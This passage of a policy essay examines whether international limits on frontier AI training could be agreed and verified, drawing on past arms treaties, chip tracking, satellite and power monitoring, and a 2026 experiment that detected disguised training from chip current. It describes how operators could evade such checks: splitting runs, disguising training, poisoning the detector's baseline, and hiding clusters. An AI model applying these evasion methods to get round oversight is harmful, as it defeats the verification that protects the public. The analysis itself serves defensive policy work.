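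Such hardware has to be compulsory, as Tegmark and Omohundro recognise, so their plan depends on legislation as much as on mathematics. An American law could bind Nvidia, but Huawei would have no reason to follow it unless China passed a similar one, and a developer refused by Nvidia could buy from Huawei instead.

A strict version of the law would also be hard to pass today, because it would effectively halt frontier AI. Nobody can yet prove much about what a large neural network will do, so chips that required a full safety proof would block careful developers as well as reckless ones. Governments could start with a narrower requirement, such as proof that a program cannot copy itself to another machine, but reckless developers could meet it and still build something dangerous.

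A law that covered only new chips would also leave older ones unsupervised. Suppose a fifth of the old chips fail each year and the world's total computing power triples annually. After three years, the old chips would provide only about 2% of the total. But if better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, the surviving chips could train models that would have needed almost 14 times the original stock at the start. The old chips would therefore become more dangerous over time. To make the law work, a government would have to register them, buy them back or move them into supervised data centres.

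Tegmark and Omohundro also describe a simpler control, similar to the regular reauthorisation that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. A regulator would steadily supply approved projects with digital tokens, and could shut a project down by withholding them. This seems more practical than a full safety proof, because the chip only has to check that a token is genuine. But whoever issues the tokens can switch off another country's AI. China would be unlikely to depend on chips that Washington could disable, and America would object to the reverse. The two countries could issue tokens jointly, but only after reaching an agreement.

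Each country would also have to trust the factory that makes the chips. Tegmark and Omohundro cite an attack in which someone adds a tiny hidden capacitor to a chip's design. A rare instruction charges the capacitor a little at a time until it opens a backdoor. A government that suspected its rival of doing this might prefer to use its own chips and choose which checks they include.

### Will developers choose safe designs anyway?

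Dalrymple and colleagues expect developers to save money by reusing a specification, which would be one reason to adopt safe designs. Suppose a developer spends $500 million on specifications and tools and then $5 million to verify each new system, while thorough testing would cost $30 million per system. Verification becomes cheaper overall after 20 systems. But the first developer pays most of the cost, and its competitors can wait and copy the specification. This is a good reason for governments to fund the early work, as Britain is doing through ARIA.

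Tegmark and Omohundro point out that checking proofs need not slow a computer down much, since it can check each proof once and store the result. They have less evidence that verified systems can do everything a neural network can. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) described a network that learned to add binary numbers. An automated tool extracted its method as ordinary code, and his team proved that the code adds any two numbers correctly. However, frontier developers are competing over far harder tasks than addition.

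Requiring AI to be safe and trusted may also limit its capability in a way that better tools cannot fix. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) defines a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, and trust as the assumption that the system is safe. It defines AGI as AI that always matches or exceeds human ability. Under these definitions, a safe and trusted system cannot be AGI.

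The reasoning resembles Alan Turing's proof that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will stop. Suppose a program asks the AI, "Will I ever crash?", then crashes if the AI answers no and runs safely otherwise. Either answer would be false, so a safe AI has to stay silent, and the program never crashes. A person who trusts the AI can work out that the program never crashes, but if the AI said so, the program would crash. These definitions are very strict and practical systems can use looser ones, so the result does not show that safe AI would be noticeably worse at useful work. But it does rule out promising that adopters would never give up any ability.

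Some developers might adopt safe designs even if they stayed more expensive, because customers would trust them more. A hospital or power company might pay extra for software with a proof, and developers would have to supply one to win its business. If Russell's templates became law, a developer would need a proof to sell in that market at all. Neither incentive works on a hacker, who wants a model that will help with the attack and would avoid one proven to refuse. A government that expects to dominate its rivals by developing powerful AI first may also accept the lost sales. Voluntary adoption could therefore make reckless developers much rarer, but those who remained would probably include some of the most dangerous.

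### A proof that a rival can check

Proofs may be more useful between governments that want to cooperate but do not trust each other. Chinese officials would have good reason to doubt an American company's claim that its system was safe. They might also doubt its test results, because the company could have chosen easy tests. But they could check a formal proof with a checker they had written themselves, without trusting the company.

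*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes software built on this principle. The software checks the results of solvers, which are programs that can search for a way to break a rule. A bug might make a solver wrongly report that there is no way, so the solver also has to supply a certificate that a separate checker can follow step by step. AI agents built and verified these checkers, one of which was as fast as the fastest unverified checker of its kind. People still have to trust the specifications and a few basic tools, such as compilers, but not the solver or the AI agents.

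Suppose America and China agree that no data centre may start a training run above a certain size. An American operator gives Chinese engineers the program that assigns work to its chips, along with a specification and a proof that the program never starts a run above the limit. By checking the proof, the engineers can establish that the program meets the specification, but they would need inspectors or secure hardware to confirm that the data centre uses it. They also would not know whether the operator has another data centre elsewhere.

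The engineers would also have to read the specification carefully. If it limits each job separately, the operator could split a banned run into five permitted ones, each continuing where the last stopped, and the proof would still be valid. A government might leave such a gap on purpose, but its rival can look for it and demand a change, much as diplomats argue over the wording of a treaty.

How useful this evidence is depends on the governments' incentives. If they are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to hold back as long as the other does, a valid proof about the other side's declared data centres may give a government enough confidence to hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state could supply perfect proofs for those data centres and still gain by racing in a secret one.

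Companies will also hesitate to show a rival their code. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might let them keep some of the code private. Omohundro suggests using a similar idea to find hidden AI projects. Countries would accept networks of sensors on their territory, with proofs that the sensors transmit nothing unless they detect a situation specified in advance. He thinks this might allow treaties that prevent "hidden rogue AIs" in the desert, though he admits he does not yet understand the dynamics well. Governments would first have to agree on where to put the sensors and what should make them transmit.

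## What past arms control agreements show

American and Soviet negotiators agreed on a sensor of roughly this kind in 1987. It checked missiles leaving a Soviet factory and showed whether each was a banned type, without revealing how the permitted ones worked. The two governments had spent decades preparing for nuclear war with each other, so the deal is good evidence that rivals can limit a dangerous technology without much trust.

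Arms control agreements are rare. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals could keep the same balance of power for less money if they agreed to cut spending. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) asks why they seldom do. The usual answer is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman consider this incomplete, because a state can prove its honesty by letting its rival's inspectors look wherever they like.

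### Why states refuse inspections

Inspectors who can look anywhere also learn things they did not come to check, such as how well a base is defended. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal therefore requires monitoring that is good enough to deter cheating but does not reveal so much that the inspecting state would gain by breaking the deal and using what it has learned.

In the earlier example of a secret racer, complying is better than cheating once inspectors catch more than one cheat in three. Suppose the inspecting state could also abandon the deal openly. Both sides would then race, which is worth 2, but the inspections would have given the inspecting state an advantage worth 4d, where d is the probability of catching a cheat. Keeping the deal is worth 4, so the state prefers to keep it as long as 2 + 4d is below 4, which means d must be below one half. Any level of inspection that puts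 d between one third and one half would suit both sides. If inspections gave the state twice the advantage, d would have to be below one quarter. That is too low to deter cheating, so no level of inspection would work.

In the model, if inspections revealed only cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting cheating was. Even a state that reacts slowly would lose nothing by signing, since it would learn of any cheating at once and respond as quickly as it would have without a deal. This may not hold for AI, because a state that has trained no frontier models for five years, and whose researchers have moved to other jobs, could take longer to respond than one that never stopped.

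Coe and Vaynman test the model on three arms races that together account for almost 40% of the world's military spending in the past two centuries. In the most striking case, Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the palaces large enough to conceal weapons work were also his homes. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with plotters. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

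States can do without inspections if they can check each other's compliance from outside. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size, total tonnage and guns of the great powers' large warships without any inspections. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. The limits held down naval competition until the mid-1930s.

The same governments failed to limit aircraft and armies. A factory that made airliners could soon switch to bombers, so only inspectors could have checked whether countries were obeying a limit. Britain refused to admit inspectors, partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. If France had learned of the shortage, it would have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

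A data centre with 100,000 chips resembles a battleship because it is large and takes months to build, while sixteen chips in an office are more like the aircraft factory.

### Missiles that looked alike

The Cold War superpowers began by limiting weapons they could monitor from space. In 1964 they discussed freezing their numbers of ballistic missiles, but the Soviet Union launched its spacecraft with the same boosters and from the same sites as its missiles, so the Americans asked to inspect both. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed. In 1972 the two sides limited long-range missiles in the SALT I agreement and relied on satellites to check compliance.

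Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the change. *Dual Use Deception*, a later study by Vaynman and Volpe (2023), gives more weight to the rockets themselves. By the late 1960s the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in hardened silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch sites, so American analysts could tell the two apart even without better cameras. The satellites improved and the rockets became more distinct within the same few years, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

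The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They travelled on mobile launchers that satellites could easily miss. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors at its most sensitive factories on those terms. The later proposal allowed intrusive inspections at a single factory. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength.

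The inspectors also had to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from the outside but carried a different arrangement of warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how experts built a detector that identified the missile by the pattern of neutrons coming from the warheads. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

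Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no equivalent of the neutron detector, meaning a physical measurement, accepted by experts everywhere, that would reveal a dangerous system before it did harm. Their point holds if inspectors have to decide whether a model is dangerous. The INF inspectors had an easier task because negotiators had already decided which missiles to ban. Under a cap on training compute, negotiators would similarly have to set a safe limit, and inspectors would only have to establish how large a training run was.

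START, signed in 1991, cut US and Soviet long-range nuclear forces and included detailed inspections. Its successor, New START, took effect in 2011 and let the United States and Russia each deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers. It also capped launchers at 800, including those in reserve, so that neither side could exceed the limits by bringing stored launchers into service. An AI treaty would similarly need to count chips in storage as well as those in use.

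New START lasted a long time without inspections. In 2023 Russia stopped exchanging data and demanded that America end its support for Ukraine before co-operation resumed. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, American officials still found no large-scale activity above the limits, though they thought Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit during parts of 2024. A state can therefore keep to a limit after it stops proving that it does. But the officials relied on years of earlier inspections and data as well as their own intelligence, and a new AI treaty would not have those earlier inspections and data.

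New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to observe its limits informally for another year. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that President Trump called this a "good idea" but his government never formally replied. On 11 February, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within the limits as long as America did. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the two countries' arsenals could nearly double if both loaded as many warheads as their missiles and bombers can carry.

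America's main objection was that the treaty left out China. A senior American official, quoted by the broadcaster RFE/RL (2026), called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate". China replied that America and Russia should cut their much larger arsenals first. An American-Chinese AI treaty could run into the same problem if a third country caught up.

The fate of New START also suggests that governments no longer separate arms control from their other disputes. China suspended nuclear talks with America in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan and American trade restrictions. Chip export controls, which are meant to preserve America's lead, are also trade restrictions, so they could make AI talks harder to start.

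### A plan that failed and a bargain that held

In 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, every nation would have handed dangerous nuclear work and control of the raw materials to an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, so no inspections ever took place.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews several explanations for the failure, including Cold War hostility, secrecy, domestic politics and reluctance to give up sovereignty. One study in the review concludes that Moscow saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. Even after surrendering its materials, America would still have known how to build a bomb, which the Soviets did not yet know. A halt to AI development could look similar to Beijing, since American companies would keep their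 better models and what they had learned from training them.

The Baruch Plan also shows that such proposals can be realistic for only a short time. According to the studies Hatz reviewed, the shock of the atomic bomb led leaders between 1944 and 1951 to seriously consider schemes that would normally have seemed naive. MIRI is counting on similar openness when it prepares a treaty text for use after a crisis.

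The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 was less ambitious and has lasted much longer. It let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons. Other members promised not to acquire any, and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to confirm that their nuclear work was peaceful. The inspections were necessary because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb.

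According to Vaynman and Volpe, many states agreed to let foreigners inspect their nuclear plants because an inspector at a reactor learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Nuclear technology has a few important uses and is usually separate from everything else. In 1967, West Germany worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but it raised no wider military objection. It even saw an advantage in inspections, since the Soviet Union would have less reason to attack if it could see that West Germany was not building a bomb.

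About 190 states belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has not stopped every determined government. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. North Korea signed, then announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested a bomb. Finke notes that many members do not recognise the withdrawal as valid, but their position has not affected North Korea's arsenal.

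The most useful idea for AI in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is to inspect a scarce input. Bomb-makers need enriched uranium or plutonium, and frontier AI developers need advanced chips. But hidden chips are harder to detect because they give off no radiation. Trained models, unlike bombs, can also be copied, so a state that smuggled out a model's weights would need far fewer chips to run the model than the developer needed to train it.

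When the superpowers signed the NPT in 1968, they could already destroy each other and shared an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from everyone else. America and China might similarly agree to keep the most dangerous AI models from terrorists and smaller states well before they accept limits on themselves.

### Poisons and germs

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans a whole class of weapons and lets inspectors visit private chemical plants. It is a closer precedent for AI than the nuclear treaties in one respect, because companies own most of what inspectors need to see. Chemical companies lobbied for limits on the inspections to protect their trade secrets, and negotiators found terms that both sides could accept.

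But most armed forces gave up little by agreeing to ban gas. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) argues that gas has some military use, if only because soldiers fight badly in masks, but that for most states its cruelty and the fear of retaliation outweigh its usefulness. In the Second World War, Germany used gas extensively but never against a power that could reply in kind. Syria's Bashar al-Assad gassed his own people, who could not retaliate either. If frontier AI offers a decisive advantage, governments will be much more reluctant to give it up than they were to give up gas.

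The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors to settle accusations of cheating. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention but secretly kept a weapons programme, as Russian president Boris Yeltsin later admitted. The convention now has 189 members, but America still accuses Russia and North Korea of breaking it, and Russia accuses America of the same.

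The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, and they would have been difficult anyway, because germs are microscopic and a laboratory can use much the same equipment to make a vaccine or a weapon. MIRI's proposed restrictions on AI research face a similar difficulty. The MIRI draft does provide for inspectors, but the United States and China could use their vetoes to protect a cheat, much as the Soviet Union could at the Security Council.

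### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 dealt with pollution rather than weapons. After a research stage under the Vienna Convention, it set binding cuts in the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, and governments later tightened them. Members report how much of each chemical they produce and trade, and they restrict trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty. The damage slowed, and the ozone layer has begun to recover.

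The chip rules in MIRI's draft would give countries a similar reason to join. Other conditions were easier for the Montreal Protocol. A country that broke the rules could save money on refrigerants, but it would not gain power over its neighbours, and the ozone layer changed slowly enough for others to respond. Companies also found substitutes for the banned chemicals. The nearest substitute for general-purpose AI would be Tegmark's "tool AI" or models designed for particular jobs. If those could provide most of the benefits, countries would give up much less by banning riskier systems, and governments would accept a ban more readily.

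The table compares these technologies with frontier AI. The entries are rough judgements, and some have changed over time.

| Technology | Physical bottleneck | Visibility | Civilian value | Number of actors | Private ownership | Speed of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Enriched uranium, plutonium | Plants are visible, their purpose less so | Moderate | Few | Low | Slow |
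| Long-range missiles | Missiles and launchers | High in silos, low on trucks | Low | Two at first | Low | Slow |
| Chemical weapons | Some key ingredients | Low | Very high | Many | High | Slow |
| Biological weapons | Almost none | Very low | Very high | Many | High | Fast |
| Ozone-damaging chemicals | Factories | Moderate | High, but replaceable | Few producers | High | Slow |
| Frontier AI | Advanced chips | High for large data centres, low for code and small clusters | Very high | Two leading states, a few companies | Very high | Very fast |

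The two best reasons to think an AI treaty could work are that AI has a bottleneck about as useful for control as the nuclear one and that, for now, it has few leading developers. But AI also has as much civilian value as chemistry and changes faster than anything else in the table, so negotiators would have to ask for a larger sacrifice and reach agreement sooner.

### Does AI escape the inspection problem?

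Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 weapons technologies, including those that no treaty limits. They asked how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. If the uses look alike, a treaty needs intrusive inspections, which reveal a great deal if the technology is also widely used.

States could rely on spies to monitor warships, which are widespread but easy to recognise, and could tolerate inspectors at nuclear plants because the plants are isolated, even though their military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are both widespread and ambiguous in this way, and they expect military AI to be one of them. Five others are cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, and space technology since 1970. The Biological Weapons Convention is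 the only agreement that limits any of these five in this period, and it cannot be verified.

Anti-satellite weapons provide their best evidence. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The superpowers tried to ban anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89 and failed each time. Yet they signed SALT II, a further agreement on long-range missiles, in 1979 and the INF Treaty in 1987. Hostility between them cannot fully explain the failures, because they agreed to limit missiles at nearly the same time.

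A cap on all large training runs might avoid half of this problem. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would not need to know whether a model was for military or civilian use, because the limit would apply to both. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the years between the world wars, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, and violations would have been easy to spot. But no government would have given up cars and lorries to get rid of tanks. The prospects for a cap on training compute depend heavily on whether governments would be as unwilling to give up more capable AI.

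Inspections could still expose secrets other than the size of a training run. Data centres may also store a company's model weights, its customers' data and military work. An inspector who copied the weights would take the most valuable thing in the building. The reviews of code and data in MIRI's draft would be especially revealing. Measuring only electricity use or chip activity would reveal much less, but it might also miss more violations.

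Coe and Vaynman suggest three things that make the trade-off easier. Better sensors let each side watch from a distance. A neutral inspectorate can report violations and keep everything else to itself, but both sides have to trust its neutrality, and the CIA's reported use of the Iraq inspections to gather intelligence has probably made that harder. Open societies also have fewer secrets to lose, but this condition is only half met here, because journalists report on American AI companies constantly while much less is public about China's. During the Cold War, a similar imbalance led the Americans to press for inspections and the Soviets to resist them.

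For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe prefer limiting how states use them to limiting what states own. A ban on AI-run attacks on hospitals, for example, would not require anyone to inspect a model. But other states can respond only after someone has broken the rule. Responding afterward may be tolerable for cyberattacks, but it is useless against a superintelligence that nobody can stop.

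### When do limits work?

Scharre and Lamberth studied attempts to restrain weapons, from ancient bans on poison to recent treaties on land mines. They group the reasons some succeeded into two categories, desirability and feasibility. A limit is desirable when a weapon seems more horrible than useful. It is feasible when states agree on exactly what it forbids, can comply in practice, can tell whether others comply, and do not need too many others to join. Whether a limit is legally binding makes little difference to its success.

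They think states could limit particular uses of military AI but not ban it altogether. Their criteria give mixed results when applied to frontier AI.

A weapon's **usefulness** matters most, and it is the factor least favourable to an AI treaty. States have rarely given up a weapon that offered a decisive advantage, which is why nuclear weapons still exist. The best hope for a treaty is that governments come to see uncontrolled superintelligence as a danger to its owner, because it would then have no military value.

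**Clarity** is difficult too. Any soldier can understand "no gas", but "no AI" would be about as practical as a promise in the 1890s to fight without industrial technology. A training limit of 10^24 FLOP is much clearer, but rules based on technical details tend to become outdated. In 1899 governments banned shells filled with poison gas, and in the First World War Germany released the gas from canisters instead. A developer under a training limit might similarly get more out of existing models by running them for longer. Scharre and Lamberth find that early bans work better when they focus on a weapon's purpose, as the ban on lasers designed to blind people does. A ban on trying to build superintelligence would follow that advice, but inspectors could not measure what a developer intends to build.

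An AI treaty is easier to reach because, at least for now, few governments would need to agree to it. America and the Soviet Union managed very complicated agreements partly because only two governments had to accept them. Peacetime limits on production have also held up better than rules about conduct in war, and a cap on AI training would be a peacetime limit on production.

Scharre and Lamberth think states keep their promises mainly because they fear that others will respond in kind. Early in the Second World War, Hitler held back from bombing British cities for that reason. This fear restrains a state only if its victim could still retaliate, which it might not be able to do after a successful AI breakout.

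### What a handful of cases can establish

Successful treaties alone cannot show what an AI agreement needs, because the features they share may be just as common among failures. The Baruch Plan failed even though, like the NPT, it would have put a scarce material under international control, so such control cannot explain why one succeeded and the other did not. The comparison also needs to include the many rivals who never began to negotiate, who are even easier to overlook.

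There are also few cases to learn from. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification since the Second World War, but only two major ones in other fields: the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that has since lapsed. Many of the nuclear agreements involved the same two countries, and each built on the one before, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of unrelated cases would.

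The failures are not conclusive either. If each of the five technologies in the dead zone had a 30% chance of producing a sound treaty, all five would still fail about one time in six. The count also depends on what qualifies as failure. Vaynman and Volpe count anti-satellite weapons as a failure of arms control, while Scharre and Lamberth list them as a case of unspoken restraint, because the superpowers held back from pursuing them even though no treaty required it.

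A signed treaty can be hard to interpret because, as Maurer (2018) argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, successful agreements have usually served several aims at once. Some supporters of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty wanted disarmament, others a more stable balance, and others an advantage over the other side. A government might therefore sign an AI treaty in the hope of slowing its rival more than itself, and the treaty could still reduce the danger.

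Trachtenberg (2025) is much more pessimistic in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, arguing that meaningful agreements are impossible because Russia and China want to overturn the stability that America wants to preserve. Yet the Soviet Union hardly shared America's aims either, and it signed the INF Treaty. An article in War on the Rocks that looked beyond American-Russian examples also found that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calm ones. A single success is enough to refute the claim that enemies can never agree, but it doesn't show how often they will.

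Hatz comes to a similar view of the nuclear analogy after reviewing 43 works that apply it to AI. Critics often object that AI is software, that private companies build it and that it changes too quickly. Hatz accepts these differences but finds that most uses of the analogy do not depend on close similarity. Researchers can use nuclear history to describe deterrence and stability, to identify plans that are likely to fail, and to make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The analogy is least reliable as a template. For instance, many of the works consider an "IAEA for AI", and most of those also stress that parts of the model would fit badly.

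Baker is more hopeful than most about checking compliance. He thinks inspectors could reduce the problem to one that nuclear inspectors have already handled, provided the new inspections concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods in advance. The neutron detector was useful in the 1980s because physicists already understood what a warhead emits. If negotiators want a similar device for AI chips, engineers will need to start work on it well before the talks begin.

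## Can limits on AI development be verified?

Negotiators have to decide what a detector for AI should detect before engineers can build it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' task into checking four claims: that the operator of a data centre has told the truth about the work its chips did, that this work was within the rules, that the chips did no undeclared work, and that nobody owns a large cluster of chips that the inspectors don't know about. A treaty that restricts research, as MIRI's draft does, adds a fifth claim, that scientists have stopped working on forbidden methods.

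A government can cheat if even one of these claims goes unchecked. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden clusters, a government that wants to cheat will hide a cluster, and its chance of getting caught will be 30%. Better checks at declared data centres would not raise that chance.

### How small a cluster matters

The size of cluster that inspectors must be able to find depends on the cap and on the speed of the chips. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. It spends more than half its time waiting for data or for other chips, so 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second is a reasonable estimate. To reach MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP, one chip would need 10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^9 seconds, or about 29,000 days. A thousand chips would take about a month, and sixteen would take about five years.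 Scher and colleagues estimate two years for sixteen chips because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed, and a little less waiting.

The H200, which some Chinese companies can now buy, does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100. A Blackwell chip is roughly 2.5 times as fast, so it would need about 11,600 days to reach the cap. Nvidia sells Blackwells in racks of 72, and a single rack could reach it in a little over five months.

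*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) studies how detection gets harder as clusters shrink. It is the main source for the last column of the table, which describes clusters of H100s.

| Chips in the cluster | Time to 10^24 FLOP with H100s | Time with Blackwells | What an observer outside would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours | A huge site that is hard to hide |
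| 10,000 | 3 days | 28 hours | Large cooling towers or chillers |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days | Cooling equipment like a hospital's |
| 100 | 10 months | 4 months | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years | Probably nothing |

To stop anyone from secretly reaching the cap within a year, inspectors would have to find every hidden cluster of about 80 H100s or 32 Blackwells. A higher cap makes this much easier. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training only above 10^27 FLOP, and a secret project would need about 80,000 H100s to reach that in a year. But a higher cap also makes it more likely that some permitted models are already dangerous.

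### Finding the chips

The most promising way to find chips is to follow them from the factory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at these few sites could record each new chip's serial number and track it to a declared data centre. MIRI's draft would have members update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until officials had certified its destruction, so nobody could falsely report working chips as scrap.

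Much of the work of verification is ordinary stocktaking that governments could begin soon. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect keeping track of chips to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because several small sites may be able to train one model together.

Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which counted about 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the remainder, but that would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and the buyers are unlikely to register them voluntarily.

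Inspectors could find almost all AI chips and still miss a dangerous number. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, they find 98.5% of existing chips. Missing 1.5% of 20.2 million chips would leave about 300,000. A government that had collected all of these in one place could reach 10^24 FLOP in under two and a half hours. The same number of chips would be much less dangerous if thousands of small firms and universities each held a few.

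Satellite images can be used to search for large data centres without anyone's permission. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts, and the equipment needed to remove that much heat is conspicuous. The chips would fit in a building of 2,000 square metres, and few American commercial buildings of that size have a cooling tower. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. This was one small test, and intelligence agencies can probably do better, but the owners of those sites were not trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a government making a serious effort might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

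Electricity records can also help inspectors find large data centres, which draw power steadily day and night, while most offices do not. But chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines draw power steadily too. Inspectors would need the local utility's co-operation, and a government could keep a secret site out of the utility's records by giving it its own generators. Small clusters would be harder to find this way, because 100 H100s use about 100 kilowatts, which is normal for a medium-sized business.

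Inspectors on site can easily see whether a building is a data centre, and they can count its chips and install cameras with existing technology. MIRI's draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. If a country had 5,000 buildings that might hold a forbidden cluster, 20 random inspections would have a 0.4% chance of reaching any given one. Inspectors therefore need a good lead from another source to choose where to go.

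Koopmanschap and Barten found that existing proposals pay more attention to watching declared sites than to finding hidden ones. A 2024 list by Wasil and colleagues is an exception. It includes satellites, electricity records, factory inspections, financial intelligence and protection for whistleblowers.

### Checking what declared chips are doing

The operator of a declared data centre would give inspectors a log of its work and save copies of each model's weights during training. The inspectors would rerun randomly chosen parts of the log on computers they trust and check whether the resulting weights approximately match the saved copies. If 5% of the entries were false, checking 50 entries would catch at least one false entry about 92% of the time (1 − 0.95^50). A company might still fabricate a log that passes, and Baker and colleagues list better tests for such forgeries among the research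 still to be done. No one has yet built a computing centre that both the US and Chinese governments would trust to do the reruns.

Rerunning the declared work shows that it was genuine, but the chips may also have done other work, so inspectors have to account for the rest of the chips' time. A data centre with 100,000 H100s provides 36.5 million chip-days a year, and a run of 10^24 FLOP uses 29,000 of them, or 0.08%. To rule out one hidden run of that size, the accounts would have to be accurate to within 0.08%. If the cap were 10^26 FLOP, accuracy to within 8% would be enough. Baker and colleagues accept that small violations could go undetected within the margin of error, and they limit most of their claims to projects that use thousands of chips for months.

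Slow network connections offer a simpler check. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates to its weights, while a chatbot mostly sends text. For a model with 100 billion weights and two bytes per update, one full exchange is 200 gigabytes, which would take almost four and a half hours over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. Training normally needs many thousands of exchanges. The same connection could carry text to more than 10,000 users at once.

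Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. They think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code. However, 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven months, and 128 Blackwells in about three. Groups of this size would therefore suit a higher cap than MIRI's.

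### A physical measurement for AI

Fujimoto and Benz objected in June 2026 that AI has no counterpart to the neutron detector. There may be one for verifying a cap on compute, because inspectors can measure the current that working chips draw and the heat they give off.

An experiment in November 2026 made this reply more convincing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a sensor to the power supply of one H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. A program learned what the current looked like when the chip was idle or serving a language model, then flagged anything different. Kimpson gave it no examples of training. He then disguised training in five ways, such as alternating it with ordinary chatbot work or running both at once. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training. It also caught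 all 188 bursts of training hidden in a day's chatbot work, typically within three seconds.

Two earlier prototypes from 2026 learned from labelled examples of training. They were right about 97% to 98% of the time, but detection fell to 43% against one disguise that was not in those examples. Kimpson's method avoids this problem because it only has to recognise permitted work.

The experiment used one chip, and much more work is needed before the method could verify a treaty. The model had 168 million weights, a tiny fraction of the size of a frontier model, and Kimpson did not test the detector against an opponent who studies it and adapts. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips changing their behaviour together, but that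 approach would need to be tested separately.

The operator can also corrupt the recording of normal work that sets the alarm's sensitivity. When Kimpson added only 90 seconds of training to that recording, the program completely missed one kind of disguised training. It still caught undisguised training and raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so it would have appeared to work in a routine test. Unlike the neutrons that the neutron detector measures from a warhead, a chip's current depends on software, which the operator chooses.

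### Devices on the cables and inside the chips

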